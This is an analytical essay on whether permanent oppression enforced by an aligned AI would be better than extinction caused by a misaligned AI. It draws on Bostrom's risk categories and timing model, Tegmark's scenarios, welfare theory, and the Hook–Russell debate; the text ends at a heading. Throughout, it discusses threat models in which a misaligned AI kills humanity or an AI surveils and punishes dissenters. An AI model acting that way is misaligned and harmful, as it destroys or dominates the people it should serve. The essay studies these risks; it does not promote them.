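# Would an oppressive future under aligned AI be better than human extinction?

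## The two outcomes and how they are compared

The development of very capable artificial intelligence could lead to an oppressive future under aligned AI or to human extinction. A woman, for example, might be offered several centuries of healthy, wealthy life on condition that she lives under a strict moral code. The code covers whom she may marry, what she may publish and how she must worship, and an AI system watches for breaches and punishes them. Nobody can repeal the code. If she turns the offer down, everyone dies, including her.

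The woman's two options correspond to two different failures. In the first, the engineers have succeeded in building an aligned AI, one that reliably pursues the aims of those it serves. With its help, its controllers have ended poverty, disease and ageing, but they also use it to enforce a restrictive value regime, meaning a lasting social order that forbids or compels conduct according to their values. In the second, the AI is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those its makers intended, and it kills everyone.

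### Where the question comes from

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) put both outcomes in the same category. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He called sudden extinction a "bang" and listed a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) among its possible causes.

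Two of his other classes include oppressive futures. In a "crunch", human life continues but never reaches posthumanity, roughly a civilisation that has left present human limits behind. For example, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might come to rule the world, keep power through surveillance or mind control, and permanently stop technical progress. In a "shriek", humanity does become posthuman but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In one of his examples, a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals, shaping the whole posthuman world to the group's idiosyncratic values. The woman's case is closer to a shriek, since she does get the wealth and the centuries of life.

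Under Bostrom's scheme, an oppressive regime counts as existential only if it lasts. He classed a Nazi-style Reich that fell after ten years as horrible but endurable, because humanity could recover from it. The hard comparison with extinction therefore arises only under lock-in, where values or institutions become so secure that they can last indefinitely. Even then, the scheme does not rank oppression against extinction, because it divides severity only into "endurable" and "terminal". For a single person, Bostrom's examples of a terminal outcome include both death and a lifetime prison sentence. He also noted that anyone who counts extinction as a disaster already assumes that it is not worse to be alive.

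Fifteen years later the physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0*, which Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarised in a line or two each. Three of them come near the present question:

- **Benevolent dictator.** An AI runs society and enforces strict rules. Everybody knows this, and most people think it a good thing.
- **Zookeeper.** An all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.
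- **1984.** Humans run a surveillance state that bans certain kinds of AI research and so permanently prevents superintelligence.

None of the three scenarios quite matches the woman's case. The zookeeper does not seem to be working for any human. The rulers in "1984" have given up the technology that would have made their subjects rich and ageless. The benevolent dictator best matches daily life under a strict code, although the summary leaves open whether people approve because life is good or because the AI has made them approve. A fourth scenario, "enslaved god", better matches the structure of power. In it, humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce enormous wealth, for good or ill depending on who controls it. Tegmark also asked people online to vote for the future they would prefer, according to an IEEE Spectrum interview with him. Such a vote ranks whole scenarios, so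 it can't show how much of a person's dislike of "1984" is due to surveillance and how much to poverty.

### What "aligned" leaves open

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the political philosopher Iason Gabriel separates the technical problem of getting an AI to follow values reliably from the normative problem of choosing those values. He points out that a safe and reliable system could still fall far short of what is best, even though "aligned" sounds like "good" in ordinary speech. He lists six things an AI might be aligned with: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, her objective interests, or moral values as an individual or a society defines them. For this question, these reduce to roughly three cases, and oppression is possible in all of them.

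An AI *aligned to an operator* works out what the person in charge means and does it. This removes the King Midas problem, where a wish comes true too literally. But Gabriel noted that a person's intentions may be irrational, misinformed or unethical, and an AI aligned this way will still carry them out.

Gabriel thought that if an AI were aligned to a group's values, shared moral beliefs would often screen out malicious aims, which is an advantage over an AI that obeys one man. But people also have preferences about how others live. He gave the example of beliefs about other people's sexuality and private behaviour, and warned that an AI that automatically counted such preferences could restrict those people's freedom. A sincere majority with a powerful AI to enforce its preferences would be enough to produce oppression, even if nobody had malicious aims.

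An AI aligned to idealised values does what people would want if they reasoned well and knew the facts. This may be the safest target, but Gabriel cited Hume's view that full information and sound means-end reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harm to others. If the AI instead serves people's objective interests, much depends on what those interests include. Gabriel's list includes autonomy, along with health, security and relationships, but a controller's list might leave autonomy out.

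Another question is whose aims count. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises it for everyday products, asking whether developers should consider only the user or also other people's goals and well-being. Current training methods don't answer this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model towards the higher-rated ones. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI* (2026), this method treats all such feedback the same, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

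### Five grades of severity

Two people can disagree about whether oppression is better than extinction simply because one is picturing a ban on alcohol and the other a labour camp. This report uses its own scale, shown below, to distinguish such cases. At every grade, people have material abundance and live in good health for centuries.

1. **A ban on some pleasures.** Drugs, gambling and pornography are gone, and the AI makes sure they stay gone. People otherwise live as they like.
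2. **Strict law over speech, religion, work and family.** This is the woman's case. The authorities require worship, treat blasphemy as a crime, assign careers and approve or refuse marriages.
3. **Total surveillance with punishment of dissent.** The AI records every conversation. Someone who criticises the rulers at dinner loses all contact with her children for a decade.
4. **Inescapable servitude.** People spend their waking hours on whatever the controllers order. They have no exit, which here means that they can neither move away nor end their own lives.
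5. **Deliberate torment.** The controllers keep some or all of their subjects alive in order to hurt them.

The grades are ordered by what controllers do to people. The order isn't meant to settle where a life stops being worth living, since one person might find grade 2 unbearable and another might get by at grade 3. A single regime can also contain several grades. A devout majority could live contentedly at grade 2 while the same AI holds a few thousand heretics at grade 5, so a person weighing the offer has to ask which group she would be in.

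The scale doesn't measure whether the controllers alter people's minds to make them approve. The woman might spend three hundred years resenting the code. Or the AI might adjust her brain in the first week so that the code seems obviously right to her, and she would spend the three hundred years at peace with it. The laws and the grade are the same in both cases. Alteration is possible even at grade 4, where it would produce willing servants. Whether being altered makes things better or worse for her depends on what welfare is.

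### Three theories of welfare

Net welfare is how good a life is for the person living it, counting everything good and bad in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that a gift to charity may be morally good without being good for the giver. It also explains that someone in permanent, terrible agony has negative well-being, a life worse for her than no life at all. In 1984, Derek Parfit divided theories of welfare into three families, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this division the standard one, even though it argues against it.

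Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, so they think losing freedom is bad for a person only if it worsens her experience, for example by causing fear, frustration or boredom. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On this view the code harms the woman to the extent that she wants to do what it forbids, or wants to be the one who decides. A ban on something she never wanted doesn't harm her. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Some include autonomy, and on their view the regime makes her life worse even if she never notices.

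The differences show in a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses against simple desire theories. A young man has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he has no conception of either life, so he stays. He gets what he wants, but a different life might have been better for him. Many desire theorists reply that what matters is what a person would want if fully informed. Children born under a grade 2 regime would all be in something like the monk's position.

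None of these theories justifies coercion by itself. A person can believe both that devotion is the highest human good and that nobody may force it on anyone. So evidence that a regime's subjects are faring well would not show that the regime is just.

### The neutral level

If the alternative is death, life under the regime is better for a person only if her well-being would be above zero, so the comparison requires a definition of zero. Broome (2004), in *A Life Worth Living*, defined the neutral level for extending a life as the level of well-being at which living on and not living on are equally good for the person. He also examined and rejected the view, which goes back to Epicurus, that extending a life is normally neutral. If that view were right, every level of well-being would be neutral, and there would be little left to compare from the person's own standpoint.

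The choice of zero does a lot of work. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, describe how researchers value extra years of life on a 0–10 scale of well-being. Leaving aside discounting and the grief of others, the sum is

years gained × (well-being − neutral level).

Thirty more years at 7 out of 10 are worth 60 points if the neutral level is 5, and 150 if it is 2. For a long life under oppression, the neutral level can also determine whether the total is positive or negative. Five hundred years at 3 out of 10 (an invented figure) are worth +500 points if the neutral level is 2 and −1,000 if it is 5, so the woman should accept the offer in the first case and prefer to die in the second.

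A neutral level of 5, the midpoint of the scale, would imply that extending life is bad for the many people alive today who report less than 5. A neutral level of 0 would imply that no life could be bad, even one of constant agony. Researchers who asked people where the neutral level lies got answers from 0.56 to 6.05, partly because some asked where life becomes worse than dying and others asked where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance. Dupret and Plant suspect that there is no universal neutral level. A hedonist has reason to put the neutral level at the point where someone is neither happy nor unhappy, while someone who thinks welfare is a person's own overall judgement of her life might let each person set it for herself.

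Setting extinction at zero also involves some assumptions: that death comes quickly, and that nothing good or bad happens to the person afterwards.

### Whose welfare counts

A personal assessment judges an outcome by how it affects people who already exist, including oneself. An impersonal assessment also counts people who would exist only if humanity survives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) models only the personal side. Choosing one assessment over the other can reverse the verdict. Bostrom noted in 2002 that if "desirable" means desirable for people now alive, even a smooth arrival at a wonderful posthuman world eighty years late would be a catastrophe, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. An impersonal assessor would regard the delay as a minor loss.

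Impersonal assessment does not necessarily favour survival under an oppressive regime, even though so many future lives depend on it. Bykvist (2007) discusses a view of Broome's on which adding a life improves the world only if the lifetime well-being in it exceeds a critical level, which Broome sets above the level of a life that is neutral for the person living it. To use invented numbers, if the critical level is 50 and a subject of the regime has a lifetime total of 40, she is glad to be alive, but her existence counts as −10 in the valuation of the world. Ten billion such subjects would make the total very negative. A classical total utilitarian, who sets the critical level at zero, would count the same lives as an enormous gain.

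### Four questions that people run together

"Would the regime be so bad?" can mean at least four things.

Whether the regime is good depends on justice and rights as well as welfare, so a person can deny that it is good while accepting that its subjects are comfortable.

Life under the regime can be compared with an ordinary mortal life today, with its freedoms and also its cancers and bereavements. For most people, life under a grade 1 regime might well be better. At grade 3 this is much less clear, and the answer would depend largely on how much the extra centuries of life are worth.

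Being better than extinction is a lower bar. From the personal standpoint, the regime only has to leave the woman above the neutral level, which it can do even if it is unjust and makes her life worse than it is now.

*Is it worth risking extinction to avoid?* People often treat this as the previous question over again, but it needs another quantity, the value of the free future that they might get instead. Call the value of life under the regime R and the value of a free future F, and set extinction at zero. Suppose that the regime is otherwise certain, and that resisting it leads to extinction with probability p and to freedom if not. On a plain expected-value calculation, resistance is the better bet whenever

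p < 1 − R/F.

If F is 100 and R is 20 (again, invented numbers), the regime is better than extinction, but it is still worth accepting any risk of extinction below 80% to escape the regime. If R is 90, the limit drops to 10%. If R is negative, even certain extinction is better than the regime. So two people can agree that the woman should take the offer when the only alternative is death, but disagree widely about how much risk of extinction to accept beforehand so that no one faces that choice.

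## The view that almost any survivable regime is better than extinction

On a personal assessment, the case for accepting the woman's offer starts with what she would lose by refusing it. People who hold this view think she would lose every good thing in her life by dying, but only some of them under a grade 2 regime. Under its code, she couldn't marry whom she likes, publish what she thinks or stay home from worship. But she would keep her parents and friends, who would no longer age either, as well as music, food, long walks, most of science and a body that doesn't hurt.

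The argument doesn't depend much on which theory of welfare is right. Most codes permit most pleasures, and a censor wouldn't care about most of what a person wants on an ordinary day. Even an objective list theorist who values autonomy usually values friendship, knowledge and health as well. The argument does require these goods to be roughly separable, so that losing one leaves the others intact. Someone could object that the other goods require autonomy, and that a friendship under surveillance isn't really a friendship. That seems too strong at grade 2, since many people have loved spouses their parents chose. It is much more plausible at grade 4, where the controllers decide how people spend every waking hour, which is one reason the view covers only *almost* any regime.

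### The God-Emperor

In 2026, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, gave a version of this view in a discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Another reader had argued that if the powerful align an AI to themselves, they will lord it over everyone else forever. The commenter asked what would happen to the masses in such a world, and imagined Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, ruling as God-Emperor over a luxurious post-scarcity utopia. He has brainwashed its citizens, who thank him for eternal life. The commenter thought this was not ideal, but arguably vastly better than any world with death and suffering, such as the present one.

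This claim is stronger than the comparison with extinction requires. If the God-Emperor's utopia is better than life today, and life today is better than being dead, then the utopia is better than being dead.

But the example is also an easy case for this view. Apart from the brainwashing, the citizens don't seem to go without anything, so their situation is a poor guide to life under a regime that takes a dissenter's children away. The example also relies on the commenter's stated guess that rich and powerful people are mostly selfish rather than cruel, and will help others when doing so requires almost no sacrifice. And the commenter wrote only that citizens *express* gratitude. Having to say thank you every morning is a small loss. If the ruler has rewritten their minds so that they mean it, the loss may be much larger, or there may be none, depending on whether engineered contentment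 counts as welfare.

### Bostrom's model

On a related question, Bostrom's paper calculates when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, given that it might kill them all. Bostrom prefers to compare AI development to a dangerous operation for a heart patient who will die soon without it, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. About 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence.

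The model begins with a constant yearly risk of death, or mortality hazard, m. A person can then expect to live another 1/m years. Bostrom sets today's hazard, m₀, at 1/40 because life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, which leaves roughly 40 years. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, so the new hazard, m₁, is 1/1,400. He considers this conservative, since a superintelligence could also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

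Suppose that launching kills everyone with probability x and otherwise gives them 1,400 years. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97%.

Years can also differ in how good they are, so Bostrom gives each period a quality weight: q₀ for life before the launch and q₁ for life after it. A quality weight is a number for how good a year of life is, with zero at the neutral level and negative numbers for years worse than being dead. Years multiplied by quality give quality-adjusted life years, a unit that health economists use to compare treatments. Without a launch, people can expect q₀/m₀ of them. With a launch, they can expect (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. So launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

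x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

Bostrom assumes that both weights are positive. He compares launching with not launching, so the alternative is an ordinary mortal life, not immediate death. He leaves the impersonal assessment for later work.

In the later versions of the model, the launch can be delayed while safety research gradually lowers its risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year, the best launch date under Bostrom's formula is almost nine years away, when the risk is still 32%. He finds that long delays are worthwhile only when the initial risk is very high and safety research advances at a moderate pace. If research is fast, the risk soon falls far enough to launch, and if it is very slow, waiting lowers the risk too little. He advises reaching the capability quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly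 before full deployment, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the real system to study.

In this model, a launch leads to either a good long life or death. Oppression appears in the paper only as a way that a *pause* could go wrong. Bostrom worries that enforcing a worldwide halt would require a strong control apparatus and push the future toward totalitarianism, and that exempting military projects could make a coup more likely. He doesn't include the chance that a successful launch leaves everyone under somebody's control, and one reader gave inescapable servitude as an example of what he had left out.

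### Restricted lives in the formula

Bostrom expected life after a launch to be better than life now, and his worked examples make it two or ten times as good, but his formulas also work if it is worse. The figures for restricted lives below come from putting lower values of q₁ into those formulas, with today's quality of life set at 1, and are not Bostrom's own. The table shows the highest risk of extinction a person could accept to get the long life instead of an ordinary one.

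| Quality of the long life | Highest acceptable risk, no discounting | Highest acceptable risk, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 72% |
| 1 | 97% | 44% |
| 0.75 | 96% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 94% | none |
| 0.1 | 71% | none |
| 1/35 | 0% | none |

Without discounting, a life 35 times as long as an ordinary one can lose most of its quality and still be better overall. Even if a regime destroyed nine tenths of what makes life good, the extra years would still justify a 71% risk of extinction. The long, restricted life would be exactly as good as an ordinary free one if its quality fell to 1/35 of the present level.

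A life at one tenth of present quality would be very bad, though. On the 0–10 scale that Dupret and Plant discuss, someone at 7 today would fall to 2.5 if the neutral level is 2. If the neutral level is 5, she would fall to 5.2, and a slightly harsher regime would push her below neutral.

When the alternative is extinction, death is worth zero and the regime is worth 1,400 × q₁, so the regime is better as long as q₁ is positive. Even a quality of 0.001 is enough, which is why the view can cover "almost any" regime.

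Resistance can still be worth the risk. If the same 1,400 years would have a quality of 0.1 under the regime and 1 in a free future, then by the rule p < 1 − R/F, resistance is worth any risk of extinction below 90%.

### Who gains from the trade, and when

These results depend heavily on the 1,400 years. If the AI extended life by only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the restricted life would have to be at least two thirds as good as life today to match 40 years of life today. Bostrom also discusses a view he calls the "full cup", on which dying before about seventy is bad but living far beyond seventy is not much better than reaching it. He rejects this view because he suspects it appeals to people mainly because old age currently brings illness, loneliness and lost abilities. If the view is right, a regime can't make up for lost freedom by extending life by centuries.

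The trade also looks better to people who are old, sick, poor or downtrodden because, as Bostrom points out, they have less to lose from a launch and more to gain. For an 85-year-old who can expect five more years, a restricted life at 1/280 of her present quality of life would be worth as much as those years, before any discounting. For a 20-year-old with sixty years ahead, the figure is about 1/23. A poor woman who already lives under strict religious law would give up very little freedom in exchange for wealth and health. If she and a well-off citizen of a free country disagree about the regime, their different starting points may be the only reason.

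The controllers also need to be the only source of long life. Several readers of Bostrom's paper asked why people shouldn't try longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) before gambling on superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would make it better to wait longer, but thought that longevity medicine had progressed slowly so far and that very few people sign up for cryonics. If ordinary medicine brought the hazard down to 1/1,400 without any regime, lifespans would be the same with or without one, so any loss of freedom would make the regime worse than the free alternative. The regime would still be better than extinction, as long as q₁ was positive.

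Most people wouldn't choose by simply adding up years, either. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He models this caution by making each extra quality-adjusted year worth slightly less than the one before, with the rate of decline taken from health economics. With his middle value for that rate and no discounting, the acceptable risk for a life at one tenth of present quality falls from 71% to about 60%. The break-even point stays at 1/35, because the two lives there contain the same number of quality-adjusted years and the acceptable risk is zero with or without this caution.

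### Discounting

Bostrom discounts future years only for pure time preference, meaning that a person cares less about a year simply because it is further away. His discount rate leaves out the chance that she won't live to see that year, because the hazard already includes it. He uses yearly rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5%.

With a discount rate ρ, a life is worth q/(m + ρ). At 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year now, so an ordinary remaining life comes to about 18 discounted years and a 1,400-year life to only about 33. The break-even quality therefore rises from 1/35 of the present level to about 56%. It is about 39% with a discount rate of 1.5% and about 68% with a rate of 5%.

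Discounting future years greatly changes the conclusion. Without it, someone with an ordinary life expectancy should prefer even a dreadful regime to an ordinary life. She should refuse a regime that halves her quality of life at a discount rate of 3%, even if there is no risk of extinction.

Discounting also changes Bostrom's advice on timing. With a 50% initial risk, safety work that cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and a 3% discount rate, the best delay is about seven years if life after the launch will be twice as good as now. If the launch will bring a regime that makes life only 70% as good as now, the best delay is about nineteen years, by which time the risk has fallen to 7%. If life will be only half as good, it is best never to launch. The paper's case for moving quickly therefore depends on the launch not leading to such a regime.

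A discount rate doesn't change whether survival is better than extinction if quality of life is constant, because shrinking a positive number never makes it negative. But discounting can change the answer when quality varies. Suppose the woman has fifty good years, at a quality of 1, followed by 1,350 years at −0.1 as the restrictions wear her down. Ignoring the chance of an early death, her life adds up to −85 without discounting and about +25 at 3%. Judged by the discounted total, she should accept the offer, but only because she now cares very little about what happens to her later. In year 900, she would have good reason to object. It seems risky to base an irreversible decision about centuries of life on present impatience.

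### Objections to the model

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, replying to Bostrom on LessWrong, objected that a count of quality-adjusted years leaves out many things people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. He thought that the surgery comparison ignored the patient's own preferences. Bostrom answered that he regarded the personal standpoint as only one component of a more complex view, worth working out separately. He said that people who worry about their children have a reason to wait, while people who worry about their ageing parents have a reason to hurry. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end needed a different analysis, which he hadn't done. He also said that most people already don't understand how most technology works, and that AI could help by explaining things better.

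The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, also complained that Bostrom put well-being before preferences. He guessed that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would think the question mad rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. He offered no survey, but the guess is believable.

These objections weaken the case for the gamble much more than the view that the regime is better than extinction. Someone who refuses to risk her ordinary life for a thousand years may still prefer a strict moral code to death. If she wants her children to live and the world to continue, those wishes count in favour of the regime when extinction is the only alternative. They would count against it only if she expected her children's lives under it to be so bad that she would rather they died.

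The same applies to the complaint that Bostrom ignores future people. One LessWrong commenter compared his standpoint to that of someone willing to kill everyone else to avoid dying. The commenter argued that, by this standard, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that real governments take an even narrower view, since they care little about living foreigners. The commenter didn't accept this, and thought almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died.

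Personal and impersonal assessments of risk can differ. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. But a person who would mourn the end of humanity has an extra reason to prefer survival under the regime to certain extinction, at least if she thinks future lives would be worth living.

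Another reader criticized the model by citing a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk x could also stand for the expected *fraction* of people who die. On that reading, killing 97% of humanity for certain to give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years is no worse in the simple model than a 97% chance that everyone dies. The reader thought that almost everybody would find the first option horrible, and that the second was worse because it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out how gains and losses are distributed. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the numbers match.

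This problem carries over to restricted lives. An average quality of 0.5 could mean that everyone lives at 0.5, or that nine tenths of people live at 1 and the rest at −4. A person who doesn't know which life she will have has the same expected welfare in both cases, but in the second, the regime is not better than extinction for one person in ten.

Häggström's other main objection concerns consent, which he said Bostrom's paper never mentions. He thinks it is reasonable to ask that a solid majority of the world's population, though not everyone, agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In his LessWrong replies, Bostrom said that one can analyse a patient's options while leaving the decision to the patient. He also expected that the processes deciding the outcome would probably not be the most legitimate ones. Consent bears more on whether anyone may impose the regime than on how it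 ranks against death. The woman's own consent would be a weak justification anyway, because she gives it under threat of death.

Kulveit and Häggström both described Bostrom's paper as a motte-and-bailey, an argument in which someone benefits from a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that certain assumptions lead to certain numbers. Bostrom wrote in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he conceded to Kulveit that people might well quote it loosely. Someone could similarly move from arguing that restricted lives are better than extinction to treating them as acceptable.

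### The positive quality weight

The case therefore works only if q₁ is above zero. Bostrom assumes this, and parts of his model depend on it. To represent caution, he raises the total number of quality-adjusted years to a fractional power, which doesn't give a real number when the total is negative. So the model can't be applied to a life worse than death without changes.

Bostrom does cite evidence that outsiders underrate hard lives. Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. Bostrom reports that more than two thirds would give up at most a month, which implies a quality weight of at least 11/12 relative to excellent health. People answering on the patients' behalf thought the patients would give up more. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less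 time. These results should make a healthy, free person hesitate before saying she would rather die than live under an oppressive regime. But the subjects were sick people, not people living under a hostile ruler, so the study can't show how much oppression would make life worse than death.

If quality of life does fall below zero, the long lifespans that made the case for survival so strong become a reason against it. At a quality of −0.1, 1,400 years amount to −140 quality-adjusted years, a loss 3.5 times the value of an ordinary remaining life. People with a way out could limit that loss, but for those without one, better medicine would increase it by prolonging their lives.

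## The view that some oppressive regimes are worse than extinction

Some people think human extinction would be better than life under certain regimes, and they give two separate reasons. The first is that people without freedom have lost whatever made survival worth wanting. The second is that a powerful AI could keep people alive in suffering far worse than death. These reasons count against different regimes. For example, a regime that kept people enslaved but contented would be a disaster on the first view, but may be no problem at all on the second.

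### Soviet rule or nuclear war

The argument about freedom is older than AI. In the 1950s, people in the West asked whether a nuclear war that might kill everyone could be better than Soviet rule over the whole world. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who had lived through Nazi rule with a Jewish wife, addressed the question in *The Future of Mankind* (1958). He wrote that the atom bomb could destroy human life, and that totalitarian rule, with its terror and its claim to control everything, could destroy the kind of life he thought worth living. He held that a free life is worth more than mere existence, so people may risk even the existence of all mankind for it. He held this view even though, according to Andren in the journal *Existenz*, he thought it most likely that humans would exterminate themselves. Andren adds that Jaspers looked for safety in states that accept limits on their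 sovereignty through treaties and shared institutions.

If Jaspers is right, a calculation like Bostrom's can't settle the question. In such a calculation, freedom is one good among several, so health and long life can make up for its loss. Jaspers treated freedom as closer to a condition of the other goods. If a year without freedom has no value, living longer can't make up for its loss, even for 1,400 years.

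The best-known version of the dispute took place in 1958 in an American magazine, the *New Leader*, between Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and former Marxist, and Bertrand Russell, who was campaigning for nuclear disarmament. Russell preferred Soviet domination to nuclear war if those were the only choices. Hook, as Russell recalled in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, found the prospect of Russia ruling the world so dreadful that he thought human extinction would be better. Russell was also horrified to hear Eleanor Roosevelt, the former First Lady, say in a BBC discussion that she would rather humanity were destroyed than succumb to Communism.

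In *The Cold War and the West* (1962), a symposium in *Partisan Review*, Hook described his own position differently. He was convinced that there would be no nuclear war as long as the free world was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons, and he called it "patently absurd" to think that the only alternatives were nuclear war and surrender. He also thought it dogmatic to predict that a war would kill everyone. On this account, Hook was accepting a *risk* of extinction to stay free, and much of what he wrote supports only that. This position is much easier to defend than preferring certain extinction to Soviet rule. By the rule given earlier, p < 1 − R/F, a person who thinks life under Soviet rule well worth living can still accept some risk of annihilation to avoid it.

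Hook did argue against survival on any terms, though. He imagined the people who died fighting Hitler asking those who later urged surrender why anyone had expected them to die fighting evils that others find perfectly tolerable to live under. In his view, they had fought for people's freedom to choose their own way of life, to be different and to say no to tyranny.

Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, partly answers this in discussing Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary famous for demanding liberty or death. Russell thought it noble to die for a good cause if the death promotes it, but merely fanatical if it almost certainly won't. Henry's death could have helped other people become free, and the soldiers who fought Hitler died so that others could live in freedom, but extinction leaves nobody to benefit. Hook had anticipated a similar point and replied that the soldiers would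 have had no reason to fight if they had foreseen the survivors giving in to another tyrant. That seems right, and it shows that the soldiers cared about more than survival, but not that they would have wanted everyone dead rather than conquered.

### Tyrannies that end and tyrannies that don't

Russell conceded for the sake of argument that Communism was as bad as its worst enemies claimed. His main reply was that people had in time reformed or swept away many dreadful tyrannies before, and that extinction would remove any chance of doing so again. He thought the same reasoning held for a Communist who would rather see humanity die than lose to the West. In his autobiography he gave the example of Genghis Khan, whom he considered horrible, and Kublai Khan, whom he considered admirable, though only a generation separated them. He admitted that Hook could have found plenty of examples pointing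 the other way. He wrote that his appeal to hope was "not a logical argument", although he expected most people to find it convincing.

On the Soviet Union itself, Russell turned out to be right. It dissolved in 1991, thirty-three years after the exchange, and a great many people whom a war in 1958 would have killed lived to see it. But Hook was worried about a Soviet state that ruled the world, and that never existed. Hook also gave three reasons why a resistance movement couldn't remove it:

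- Earlier resistance movements had depended on countries that were still free, or still hostile to the tyrant.
- A Communist dictatorship sets up its own underground, the better to destroy the real one.
- A government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or die with them, and people who had surrendered once to avoid the bomb would have the same reason to surrender again.

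Jaspers had seen the first difficulty in 1945. Printculture's *Spoken in 1945* reproduces a passage from *The Question of German Guilt* in which he imagined a dictatorship conquering the English-speaking countries from within. He wrote that there would then be no outside, and so no liberation. He added that man cannot be enslaved forever, but thought this would be a very distant comfort. A regime that enforces its code with AI and stops anyone from building a rival AI could have all of Hook's advantages and more.

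Russell's reply is stronger the sooner the regime is likely to end, relative to how long people live. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the woman weighing the offer has Bostrom's yearly risk of death, 1/1,400, and the regime has a constant yearly chance h of ending. Each year of life after it ends has a quality of 1. Her life as a whole then has a value above zero if her years under the regime are better than −1,400 × h. If h is 1/100, the limit is −14, so even years of great misery would be worth enduring for what comes after. If h is 1/10,000, the limit is only −0.14. If the regime can't end, the limit is zero, and hope adds nothing to the case for surviving.

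Long life also affects the strength of Russell's reply. In 1958, the people who would have endured Soviet rule were largely of a different generation from those who would have enjoyed its collapse. If nobody ages, they are mostly the same people. This makes the reply stronger if the regime will eventually fall, but the reply has no force if the regime is permanent.

Russell's own reason for saving humanity also may not support survival under a permanent oppressive regime. At the start of the book, he imagined the last man pleading for the species before Osiris, the Egyptian judge of the dead. Russell wished the man could say that human life had generally been happy, but he thought most people since the invention of agriculture had lived lives of hardship and excessive toil. He rested the plea instead on what humans might still achieve in knowledge, art and love. A permanent regime could rule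 out most of that, so to defend survival under it, he would have needed to claim that its subjects' lives are worth living as they are. That is plausible at grades 1 and 2, with abundance and good health. At grade 3 and above, where it is less plausible, Russell can't appeal to future achievements instead.

### The kind master

Hook and Jaspers had terror in mind, but the woman's regime might be gentle most of the time. In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people can be unfree without being treated cruelly. He defined domination, roughly, as being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not that power is used. A slave with a kind master may go for years without being beaten or even given an order, but Pettit counted her as unfree because she can do much as she likes only as long as her master lets her. She has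 reason to watch his moods, flatter him and avoid annoying him. A law, by contrast, can restrict citizens without dominating them if they control the people who make it.

Controllers whose AI nobody else can check dominate everyone under them, even if they ban only gambling or nothing at all. Domination depends on what controllers could do, while the severity scale ranks what they actually do. If they can move a subject from grade 1 to grade 5 tomorrow, she is about as dominated as someone who already lives at grade 3. So if domination alone made a life worse than death, people would be better off dead under even the mildest permanent regime.

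It is very hard to believe that domination alone makes a life not worth living. By Pettit's standard, most people who have ever lived were dominated, including slaves, serfs, subjects of absolute kings and wives whose husbands held legal power over them. Many of those lives were wretched, but hardly anyone thinks that nearly all of these people would have been better off dying young. Pettit didn't claim this either. His theory is about political freedom and what governments ought to protect. It supports the claim that the regime makes life worse and is unjust however comfortable its subjects are, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone's life falls below the neutral level.

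One could defend the stronger conclusion with Jaspers's claim that nothing is worth having without freedom, but the earlier examples of the monk and the happy arranged marriages count against that claim.

Domination is also dangerous because a kind master may change his mind or be replaced by a cruel one. If a gentle regime had a 5% chance of turning cruel each century (an invented figure), the chance of it turning cruel within fourteen centuries would be about 51%. Someone who dreads domination largely for this reason is objecting mostly to the suffering that might follow.

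### Outcomes worse than death

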